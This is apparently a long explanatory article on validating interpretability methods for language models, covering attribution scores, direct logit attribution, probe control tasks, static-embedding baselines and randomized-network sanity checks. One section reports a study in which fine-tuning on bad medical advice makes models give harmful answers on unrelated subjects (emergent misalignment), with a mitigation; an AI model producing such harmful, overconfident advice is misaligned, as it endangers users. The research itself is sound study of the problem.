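An attention weight seems to have no fixed factor. However, a head transforms each vector before adding it to the output:

output at position i = Σ a_ij f(x_j), where f(x) = W_O(W_V x + b_V)

Here a_ij is the attention weight, x_j is the vector at position j, and b_V is a bias. The function f is the same for every text. A token with a large attention weight contributes little if f(x_j) is short, so *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed scoring tokens by a_ij‖f(x_j)‖.

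Earlier work had found that BERT pays very high attention to the marker that separates two passages. Applying this norm-based analysis to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages showed that the marker contributed little, because its transformed vectors were short where the attention was high. The rank correlation between attention and vector length was −0.69 for the marker and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

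The transformed vector also tended to be longer for rarer words. When Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least common, the rank correlated at 0.75 with the average length and at 0.06 with the average attention weight. When they excluded markers, full stops and commas, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. So if norm-based scores in BERT pick out the informative words in a sentence, a word-frequency list might pick out many of the same words.

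The norm seems to matter less for ordinary tokens in newer models. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) examined five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Within a head, the value vectors W_V x of all tokens after the first had nearly the same length, while the first token's was typically 3 to 10 times shorter.

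Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add a third factor, the cosine similarity between a token's transformed vector and the layer's total attention output. A long vector perpendicular to that output contributes nothing in its direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, they measured how much of the variance in the full three-factor score simpler products explain:

| Product | First token | All later tokens |
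|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Attention × norm | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Attention × cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Norm × cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 |

Norm alone explained nothing for later tokens, so a norm baseline can't account for much of the score. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the full score was also better than attention, with or without the norm, at identifying the tokens whose removal did the most damage.

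In a model that reads from left to right, no other token can influence the first position. If every text begins with the same start marker, the vectors at that position are identical in every text, at every layer, so they are static. They still affect the model's predictions, which got steadily worse when Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vectors toward zero. They attribute this to the value vectors pointing away from those of other tokens and cancelling the sum of many small, unwanted attention weights.

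Heads also differ in how informative their attention is. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, note that averaging attention over all heads gives accurate attributions for some models and very poor ones for others. They fit one coefficient per head to the measured effects of removing parts of the input. Weighting the heads' attention by these coefficients did about as well as methods that repeat the removals for each new text. The coefficients are the same for every text, but fitting them takes data, so they can't be computed from the weights alone.

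### Predicting the score and testing what is left

A test of any input attribution score can follow four steps:

1. Compute the score on a set of texts and fit a predictor that uses each token's identity, embedding norm and frequency.
2. Apply the predictor to separate texts. Its R² there is the share of the variation in scores that doesn't require context.
3. In the text of interest, subtract the prediction from each token's score. Compare the remainder with the remainders for the same token in other contexts, and report only tokens that stand out.
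4. Remove or replace those tokens and check whether the output changes more than it usually does for them.

A token's identity already determines its norm and frequency, so these two improve a prediction of the score only for tokens too rare to have a reliable average score. The prediction that leaves identity out is the closest to a weight-only baseline. Gradient scores can be negative, and a large embedding norm increases the size of both positive and negative scores, so their absolute values are worth predicting too. Position should be a separate variable. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) slides a window along the text so that each word gets a score at every position in the window, which makes it easy to separate position from identity.

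Step 3 requires more than showing that a token's score varies. *Assessing Word Importance Using Models Trained for Semantic Tasks* (2023) compared the lowest and highest scores of each word that occurred at least 100 times. The gap was large for most words, and the study concludes that the scores depend strongly on context. But one unusual sentence in a hundred can produce a large gap even if the word's average score predicts the other 99 almost perfectly. The share of variance within words, as opposed to between them, would be a better measure.

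In step 4, removing "Kyoto" may have a large effect in any text, so the ablation results need the same subtraction as the scores. Setting embeddings to zero also changes long embeddings more than short ones. This could favor gradient times input through the same effect of embedding length that the test is meant to detect. Deleting the token or replacing it with another word is a useful second check.

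Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate scores with the linear datamodeling score, which suits this comparison. It removes random sets of tokens and correlates the total score of the remaining tokens with the probability of the original output. Computing it for both the real scores and the predictions from step 1 would show how much the context-dependent part adds.

The baseline can also be a task in which no token should matter. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset contained only full stops and commas. The models performed at chance on new sequences, so a neutral method should have picked each token type and position about equally often. But all six attribution methods had preferences that random noise couldn't explain. In ModernBERT, plain gradients strongly favored the start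 of the sequence, while integrated gradients favored full stops over commas.

Such preferences are a reason to be cautious about reading meaning into a highlighted comma, but they aren't necessarily errors. A model trained on random labels can still respond more to full stops than to commas, for no useful reason, and an accurate attribution method would show that. Adebayo and colleagues randomize a model's weights to test whether saliency scores depend on its training at all.

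### Attribution and surprisal in fine-tuning data

Attribution can also trace a trained model's behavior back to its training data. Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. To find the tokens responsible, Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, scored each of 409,330 tokens in the advice by how much fine-tuning raised its log-probability. In both Llama and Qwen, the highest-scoring tokens included few medical terms and many words expressing unwarranted certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe".

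The scores correlated at 0.68 with surprisal, the negative log-probability that the original model gave the token. Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because a log-probability can't rise above zero. A token that starts with a probability of 0.9 can gain at most 0.11 nats, while one that starts at 0.01 can gain up to 4.6. Words of certainty might therefore score high only because the original model gave them low probabilities.

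Masud and Parvez tested whether surprisal explains why words of certainty are overrepresented among the top 1% of scores. They divided the tokens into five equal groups by surprisal and repeated the comparison inside each group. In Llama, words of certainty were still overrepresented in every group, by factors of 1.03 to 2.18, with a median of 1.86. In Qwen the median was only 1.10, although the overall effect had been slightly larger than in Llama (2.6 compared with 2.4). The effect therefore persists in Llama, while surprisal explains most of it in Qwen. Surprisal depends on context, but the same method works for static baselines such as norm or frequency.

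Masud and Parvez also trained new, smaller models while ignoring the loss on the 40% of tokens with the highest scores. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 8.6% to 0.4% in Llama and from 4.5% to 0.1% in Qwen. Ignoring a random 40% didn't help. This is strong evidence that the selected tokens matter, but the random tokens were less surprising on average than the selected ones, so ignoring the 40% with the highest surprisal might have worked just as well. Masud and Parvez leave a surprisal-matched comparison to future work.

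### Direct logit attribution and erasure

Direct logit attribution takes the output c of a head, neuron or MLP and multiplies it by a token's unembedding vector:

score = (c · γu_w) / s

A neuron's output vector is fixed, so only its activation and the scale s vary between texts. A head's output varies more, but its average over many texts may already point toward certain words. Multiplying that average by γu_w predicts the score without using the text of interest.

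Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head for which such a prediction should work almost perfectly, in the first layer of a small four-layer model. They looked for words whose unembedding vectors aligned with the head's usual output and wrote prompts that made those words natural continuations. For example, the model continues "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom". Direct logit attribution gave the head a sizeable share of the credit for preferring "bottom" to "top". But when they fed the head 300 unrelated texts instead, its score stayed about the same, while the scores of other high-scoring heads changed a great deal.

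Most of the head's apparent contribution also disappears before the end of the network. Six of the eight heads in the third layer write in the opposite direction and together remove about 91% of the first head's output. Preventing them from reading that output stopped most of the removal, so they were responding to it, not opposing it by coincidence. Direct logit attribution credits the first head with its full output and the later heads with an opposing contribution, although the two largely cancel. This is one head in one small model, and the researchers chose the prompts to expose the problem. Their check is easy to repeat on other components by feeding them unrelated text and seeing whether their scores change.

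Cancellation can also depend on the text. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studies heads in GPT-2 XL that find a name earlier in the text and raise its logit. Later "copy-suppression" heads attend back to the predicted name and lower its logit. Removing the earlier heads leaves the later ones less to suppress, and other components may also compensate, so the prediction can change less than the direct score implies. A small ablation effect therefore doesn't prove the component did nothing in the intact model.

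The method also makes errors that a static baseline won't detect. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that the direct score misses a component whose output becomes relevant to the answer only after a later MLP transforms it. In Oskin's 12-layer model, neurons in the later half got about twice as much direct credit as neurons in the earlier half. Yet removing the 16 highest-scoring neurons from the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half.

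Even the direct effect is only approximate, because removing a component changes s, which rescales every other contribution. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the standard score, which keeps s fixed, with the result of removing each head's output from the final vector and recomputing s. The two differed by 49% of the average effect in GPT-2 small, and by zero in a version fine-tuned to work with a constant scale.

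### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph extends component attribution to the connections between components. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes the usual construction, which replaces the model's MLPs with transcoders. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active transcoder features and the candidate next tokens, and each edge's weight estimates how much one node contributes to another. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that the method freezes the attention patterns. For a direct connection, the edge weight is the source feature's activation times a virtual weight. For a connection through an attention head, the edge weight also includes the frozen attention.

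A strong edge may therefore appear in every text that activates its two features. Comparing the edge's strength in one text with its average over other texts, which ERA and TWERA summarize, shows whether the connection is unusual in that text. No published study has made this comparison systematically.

The graph describes the replacement model, so features have to be ablated in the original model to test it. *DifFRACT* (2026) shows how to do this in an image generator. It switches off one feature at a time, runs the original model and compares the changes in other features with the graph's predictions, for 870 ordered pairs of features per graph.

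### Routing weights that follow a fixed schedule

In some cases the static prediction is exact. Block Attention Residuals is a design in which each attention or MLP step receives a weighted mixture of earlier parts of the network, instead of their plain sum. A softmax produces the weights, so a researcher can read off how much each step takes from each source. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, loaded an ordinary Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters into this design. The model had never learned any routing, so the software used a default schedule. With S sources available, the most recent one gets a weight of

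e³ / (S − 1 + e³)

and the others share the rest equally. This is 0.95 for two sources and 0.74 for eight. Averaged over the network, the formula predicts 0.840, and Javadov measured 0.840. The weights look like a finding about information flow, but they contain nothing learned and don't depend on the text.

Blocking the most recent source cut the model's accuracy on a retrieval task from 56% to 31%, so the fixed weight on that source mattered a great deal. Ablation alone wouldn't have revealed that the weight was fixed, because blocking a pathway can have a large effect whether or not its weight depends on the text.

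Javadov ran the same tests on a model trained with the design from the start, where the weights do respond to the text. The size of a weight was still a poor guide to how much the source mattered. In the MLP steps, the most recent source had an average weight of 0.60, and blocking it lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.25. The token embeddings had a weight of 0.23, but blocking them lowered the log-probability by 6.38. These numbers come from one small model and 200 artificial prompts, so the pattern may differ in other models.

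## Testing a probe

A probe can recover a property that the network didn't need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes on the networks' sentence vectors still distinguished past from present tense with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Probes on networks trained with mixed tenses were hardly more accurate.

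Much of this information came from the GloVe word vectors that every network started training with. When Ravichander and colleagues started one network from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82% to 61%. About two thirds of the probe's advantage over guessing therefore depended on fixed vectors trained for another purpose.

### Control tasks

The probe may also learn the property from its own training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeping that label wherever the word appears. "Dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. Nothing in the language links "dog" to that label, so the probe has to memorize it. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. These are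 their results for the first contextual layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network probe scores a tenth of a point higher on the real labels, but it can learn almost any assignment of labels to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the usual way to limit such probes, slightly lowered its selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer worked much better.

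Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's next layer, but its selectivity rose to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to extract there, so the probe has to rely on something else. The higher selectivity doesn't prove that this layer represents part of speech better, since anything that obscures word identity will raise selectivity. Conditional probing handles this problem more directly, because both of its probes receive the word's embedding.

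*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. Its method, which extracts properties by prompting the model, reached 74.5% accuracy on random labels, within 20 points of its accuracy on real ones. That would make it the least selective method in the study, although another test in the study suggested the opposite. The model's vectors identify each word, and a random label depends only on the word, so some of the control accuracy may come from the model. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids tuning probes for selectivity. It measures the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the vectors, and memorization increases that number.

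Besides word identity, a probe can use a vector's position as a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which vectors from a chain of reasoning will produce a correct answer when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing position alone. The control therefore shuffles the real labels only among vectors at the same position. The probes are scored by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing. All 50 probes beat the control, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs, which also preserves the link between position and label. On a task with nested brackets, the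 control probes scored 24%, exactly what position alone predicts, while the real probes scored 100%.

A selective probe can still succeed without using anything the forward pass computes. GloVe places related words near each other, and a linear probe can use that arrangement without memorizing anything. Detecting this requires rerunning the same probe on fixed vectors.

### Places and dates from averaged word vectors

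In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through Llama 2 and trained linear probes on the vector at each name's last token. The probes' R² was 0.88 to 0.91 for the places' coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for the figures' years of death, depending on the model's size. They concluded that language models learn more than superficial statistics and "possess basic ingredients of a world model".

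Barenholtz repeated the analysis with the same names, train-test split and kind of probe, but represented each name by the average of its words' static vectors. With GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

Word associations can predict coordinates because texts about places in the same region share vocabulary. In GloVe, the names of places farther east tend to be closer to British spellings such as "organising", and those of places farther west to "ucla" and "purdue". Similarity to a single word can correlate with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, although none of the words refers to a coordinate.

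The idea has a history. Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative positions of cities from word co-occurrence in 2009. In 2021 Liétard and colleagues found BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 no better than Word2Vec at predicting where cities are. Gurnee and Tegmark discussed this work but objected that it covered only a few hundred well-known cities, with fairly weak correlations, and that the language models were small. The new comparison removes the objection about the number of places. The objection about model size holds up well, because Llama 2 has a clear lead. Barenholtz scored these representations on one shared set of test names:

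| Representation | Latitude, R² | Longitude, R² | Year of death, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec, averaged over the name | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2-7B input embedding, last token | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama-2-7B input embeddings, averaged | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-2.8B, selected layer | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B, selected layer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

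Llama's own input embeddings, averaged over the name, do about as well as the outside word vectors. The model's layers add between 0.26 and 0.35. Each name went through the model with no other text, so this gain can only come from combining the name's tokens and retrieving what the model has learned about that combination.

Part of the work is identifying the person or place. The Wikipedia2Vec vectors described earlier supply that identification, because each belongs to one article. On names that have such a vector, they compare with the language models as follows:

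| Representation | Coordinates, R² | Median error | Year of death, R² | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, words of the name | 0.61, 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Barenholtz describes the article vectors as matching Pythia on coordinates and Llama on year of death. That is true of R², but Pythia's typical error on places is half that of the article vectors. R² squares the errors, so a few places predicted on the wrong continent can cancel out good accuracy everywhere else. The article vectors also have a considerable advantage because it is already settled which person or place each one refers to, so their match with Llama doesn't show how Llama gets its answer.

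### Knowing the country without having a map

Gurnee and Tegmark had seen that their evidence had a weakness, because a model might encode only which country a place belongs to. The probe could then learn each country's coordinates from its training examples and put every town at its country's center. In that case, the map would be in the probe rather than in the model.

Barenholtz built an oracle that is given each test place's true country and predicts the average coordinates of that country's training places. It reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any language model. The equivalent oracle, given the century instead, reached 1.00 for year of death. Sorting by country or century is therefore enough to produce a very high R².

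A real map should also order places correctly within a country. To test this, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predictions and from the true coordinates, then correlated what was left. The oracle scores zero because it gives every place in a country the same prediction. For latitude, the correlation was 0.06 for GloVe, 0.20 for Pythia and 0.35 for Llama. In the same test within centuries, no representation exceeded 0.12. Barenholtz concludes that the models' advantage lies mostly in coarse sorting.

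How low these correlations are depends on what an imprecise but genuine map would achieve. Suppose a map or timeline is right except for random errors, equally large everywhere. If a fraction f of the total variance lies within groups, a linear probe with a given R² should have a within-group correlation of

r = √( R²f / (R²f + 1 − R²) )

In these data f is about 0.04 for latitude within countries and 0.004 for year of death within centuries, which gives:

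| Representation | Latitude within countries | Expected from a blurred map | Year within centuries | Expected from a blurred timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The results for centuries match what a blurred timeline would produce. A timeline with median errors of 95 years or more couldn't put people who died in the same century in order, so the test can't distinguish a timeline from a set of century labels. The results for countries are more informative, because all three representations do worse than a blurred map would. This supports the view that they sort places by country better than they arrange them within a country. The size of the shortfall is only approximate, because the comparison makes the crude assumption that errors are equal everywhere.

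### Removing what the static vectors predict

Barenholtz also removed the part of the models' activations that static vectors linearly predict, and trained new probes on the remainder. For Llama, R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 on coordinates, and from 0.78 to about 0.3 on year of death. The removed part accounted for a third or less of the activations' variance. The two control removals, which used random directions and mismatched static vectors, made almost no difference.

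Country information that GloVe and Llama share can explain the drop, since removing country membership alone reduced R² to 0.01 or less. Even a model with a perfect map would lose much of its score if someone removed everything that correlates with the country. The experiment shows how much the two representations share, but it can't show what form the shared information takes inside Llama, so the drop is not strong evidence that the model's geography consists of word associations.

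In a follow-up test, Barenholtz removed country membership from Llama's activations and trained another probe on what remained. This probe scored 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude at ordering places within countries, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the ordinary probe. The ordinary probe gets most of its score from separating countries, so it probably makes poor use of finer differences. Llama's activations evidently contain more detailed geography than the first test suggested.

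Most of that detail isn't linearly predictable from static vectors either. Removing the static part as well lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing an equally large random part left them at 0.54 and 0.52. For historical figures, the weak ordering within centuries fell from 0.13 to 0.03, so nearly all of it overlapped with the static vectors. This evidence for something beyond fixed associations is considerably stronger for places than for dates.

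### Countries and continents the probe never saw

A random test set contains places from countries that are also in the probe's training data. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore withheld one whole country at a time from that data. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own predicted position was, so chance is 0.5. In Llama-2-70B, the error on places rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when their country was withheld. For historical figures, withholding a century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119.

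The probes often put a country left out of their training data in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features. They add that a hierarchy of regions larger than countries could produce the same result.

Barenholtz withheld whole continents from the probe's training data, and the probe failed with every representation. R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude with Llama, and −0.52 and −0.89 with GloVe. A negative value means predicting the average location would have been better. But this test is severe. With the Americas withheld, the probe has to predict longitudes far to the west of nearly everything in its training data, and Llama, Pythia, GloVe and Word2Vec all had median errors above 140 degrees there. A probe could fail this test even on a model that encodes locations accurately.

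Withholding long periods of history separated the language models from the other vectors more clearly. R² was 0.19 for Llama and 0.11 for Pythia, but −0.11 for GloVe, −0.16 for Word2Vec and −0.27 for the article vectors. The article vectors had nearly equalled Llama on a random split, so this is some evidence that the language models encode time in a way that carries over better to new periods. For places, a fairer comparison would be to run static vectors through the test with one missing country, which requires much less extrapolation.

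### The pain axis

Claims about a model's inner states rest partly on the same kind of decoding. For *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) wrote 200 short sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". Half describe physical, social or other pain, and the rest are controls about fear, other negative emotions, bad events, harmless sensations or nothing emotional. For each of 25 models, they subtracted the average activation for the controls from the average for pain, after removing the directions along which the controls vary most. The resulting direction separated pain from controls on held-out sentences with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00.

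Barenholtz applied the same procedure to averaged word vectors and got an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88. An earlier review had got only 0.73 with keyword counts and concluded that the separation wasn't lexical, but keyword counts were too weak a baseline to support that conclusion. The word vectors did much worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71, while the language models reportedly separated the two in every case.

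Static vectors also reproduce part of the evidence that the direction is specific to pain. In the language models, its average cosine similarity with a fear direction is only 0.12, but the recipe lowers this similarity by subtracting the controls, which include the fear sentences. When both directions are computed against neutral sentences instead, the similarity rises to 0.58 in the language models and to between 0.54 and 0.61 in static vectors.

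Tagliabue and colleagues responded in a new version of their paper, which credits Barenholtz with the idea for the test. Their own static baselines separated pain from controls at 0.84 to 0.88, so the two sides agree on that number. They argue that word vectors would also have to reproduce the direction's other properties, and report that they don't:

| Test | Average of 25 language models | Four static embeddings |
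|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of pain directions from two sets of sentences | 0.61 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Harm to the model minus the user's suffering | 1.03 | −0.44 to 0.30 |
| Rank of gaslighting among 21 kinds of conversation | 1st | 4th to 10th |

The middle row comes from 420 short conversations. The user mistreats the model in some and describes their own suffering in others. Projections onto the pain direction, measured in standard deviations, are much higher for mistreatment in the language models but not consistently so in the word vectors.

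This is good evidence against the simplest lexical explanation, because an average of word vectors carries little information about who is suffering. But it doesn't justify the broader conclusion that statistical correlations between words can't account for the result. Static vectors capture those correlations poorly, because each word has only one vector and averaging discards word order. A language model could learn much richer correlations that depend on context.

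The conversations also differ in grammar, since the harmful messages use "you" and the suffering users write "I". To check whether this affects the score, Tagliabue and colleagues wrote 60 kind messages addressed to the model. These scored −0.03 on average, compared with 0.43 for harm and −0.35 for neutral conversations. Harm clearly raises the score, but kind messages produce about two fifths of the same rise above neutral conversations.

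### Stories that never name the emotion

Researchers often try to rule out a lexical explanation by keeping the obvious word out of the text. In a 2026 paper on emotion concepts, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who feel a given emotion, without using its name or any direct synonym. They then derived a direction for each emotion from the model's activations on those stories.

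The ban still allows the rest of the emotion's vocabulary. In the paper's example for "desperate", a man has lost his job, his wife has left him and he faces arrest. Words for such events often appear near "desperate" in ordinary text, so their static vectors already point toward the vector for "desperate".

The original stories aren't public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that someone else had generated with a Qwen model from the same instructions. Averaged word vectors separated each emotion from the other eleven with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 on topics absent from training. Classifying stories with these vectors gave the right emotion out of twelve 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common one.

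Barenholtz also built directions without any stories, by comparing the static vector of each emotion's name with those of the other eleven. These directions still reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80, so the name's static vector was enough to recognize many of the stories, even though the stories avoided the name.

A separate test used Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUC only from about 0.80 to 0.79, so most of the signal came from other words. None of this measures how much Claude's activations add to the word vectors, because nobody has scored both on the same stories.

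### Floors, ceilings and causal evidence

A probe's score can be hard to interpret without knowing the highest score the method can reach. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, used BERT's input embeddings to predict the properties that people list for everyday concepts. On one dataset with 2,526 possible properties, the method scored 0.25 out of a possible 1, close to the 0.27 it scored when they gave it the correct properties as input. They attribute this low ceiling to the sparsity of the dataset, in which each concept has only a small fraction of the possible properties.

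Shuffling the properties lowered the score from 0.25 to 0.10. That is a large drop, although the paper describes the two scores as nearly the same, and the embeddings clearly contain information about these properties before any layer has run. Another control supports the paper's caution better. Replacing each concept's true category with a random one lowered the score only to 0.23, so an overall score may barely depend on whether the probe has learned the property of interest.

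Fixed vectors can't serve as a baseline for experiments that change the model while it runs. Gurnee and Tegmark found that holding a single neuron in Llama-2-7B at different activation values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, film or book. The pain researchers and the emotion researchers both changed their models' behavior by adding directions to the activations. Barenholtz excludes such results from the comparison with fixed vectors. Unlike decoding, these experiments provide evidence that a direction affects the output, but they need their own controls.

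### A checklist for reporting a probe

1. State whether the claim is that information is present, that the model computes it from context, or that the model uses it.
2. Run the same probe, on the same items and the same split, with the model's averaged input embeddings and with several outside static embeddings. On year of death, fastText's R² was 0.15 higher than Word2Vec's.
3. Report how much the activations add to the best baseline, as well as the two separate scores.
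4. Include a control task. Randomize the labels in a way that preserves the likeliest shortcut, such as word identity or position.
5. Score an oracle that knows only each item's group. Then report accuracy within groups, together with the value that an equally accurate but blurred representation would give.
6. Withhold whole groups from training, and run the baseline on the same test. Note where success would require extrapolating beyond the training range.
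7. Report a typical error in kilometers, years or other natural units next to R². Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole groups, because places in one country aren't independent.
8. Choose the layer without looking at the test items. The best of 30 layers has an unfair advantage over a baseline with a single vector.
9. If the test texts avoid a word, run the static baseline on them anyway.
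10. If a static baseline fails, report that the result needs more than averaged word vectors. Don't conclude that word associations play no part.
11. For a claim that the model uses the property, add an experiment that changes the property inside the model and measures the output.

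## Comparing with randomized networks and random directions

A randomized network tests whether a result requires training, whereas a static baseline tests whether it requires a forward pass. The researcher replaces some or all of a model's learned weights with random numbers, applies the same interpretability method to the altered copy, and compares the results. If they match, the original result isn't evidence of learned computation, because the copy's only learned weights are those the researcher left in place.

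### Saliency maps from untrained networks

The test comes from image recognition, where a saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took a network that recognizes objects in photographs and replaced its weights with random ones in 17 steps, from the output end to the input end. They made new maps after each step.

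Maps based on the plain gradient changed considerably, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients, looked the same even after all the trained weights had been randomized. A guided backpropagation map of a bird shows the bird's outline, and an edge detector produces much the same picture without using a network. A viewer could easily mistake the outline for evidence that the network relies on the bird's shape.

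Adebayo and colleagues also tested gradient times input. When they ignored the signs of the scores, the ranking of pixels stayed similar after randomization, because the image is one of the two factors. With signs included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Token embeddings are a fixed factor in the same way, so a randomization test of a language model's attribution scores should compare signs as well as sizes.

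In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorized over 95% of them. These networks have trained weights, but nothing they learned helps them classify new images. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

But a method may still be useful even if its map doesn't change. In a picture with one object, an accurate map and an uninformative one may both outline that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test. Tests on language models would likewise benefit from texts in which several words could plausibly have determined the output.

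### Sparse autoencoders on randomized Pythia models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained separate SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each:

| Version | Token embeddings | Layers |
|---|---|---|
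| Trained | trained | trained |
| Randomized except embeddings | trained | random, with each trained matrix's mean and variance |
| Fully randomized | random, with the trained mean and variance | random, with each trained matrix's mean and variance |
| Step 0 | Pythia's values before training | Pythia's values before training |
| Noise control | a new random vector each time a token occurs | trained |

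They then scored 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature from texts that activate it. The model was then given the description and texts with some tokens marked, and classified whether the marked tokens were the ones that activate the feature. Guessing scores 0.5.

In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and all three randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and randomized models about equally well. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as model size increased.

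Comparing the trained model with the version that keeps the trained embeddings shows what the trained layers add, and comparing that version with the fully randomized model shows what the trained embeddings add. These description scores differ little in either comparison. An SAE can evidently score well as long as each token has the same vector every time it appears, even if that vector is random. The noise control removes this consistency, and the scores fall sharply. But it also gives the trained layers inputs unlike any in their training, so lost consistency may not be the only cause.

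Examples from the version with trained embeddings suggest that the SAEs are finding single-token features, such as one in layer 12 that activates on "small" and one in layer 24 that activates on "tasks". In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the paper, one researcher replied that single-token features are the easiest kind to describe, so a high average score is unsurprising. Another participant expected randomized models to have much lower-quality features than trained ones.

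Heap and colleagues' own data support both replies. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens in the texts that activate it most. A feature that activates only on "small" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that activates equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Average entropy rose with depth in trained models but stayed low in randomized ones.

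A group of features with both high entropy and good descriptions distinguished the trained Pythia-6.9B. In the randomized versions, descriptions generally got worse as entropy rose. High entropy alone isn't enough, because the noise control had it too, and its descriptions predicted almost nothing. The share of features that are high on both measures would therefore be a better statistic than the average score.

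Entropy is still a rough guide to contextual computation. A feature for "dog", "dogs" and "Dog" has fairly high entropy but may need no context, while one that activates on "bank" only near "river" has an entropy of 0. WeightLens's single-token check would distinguish these cases.

The description score also seems insensitive to the SAE's quality. Heap and colleagues trained a very small SAE on Pythia-1B that reconstructed the activations much worse than the full-sized one, but its descriptions scored about the same.

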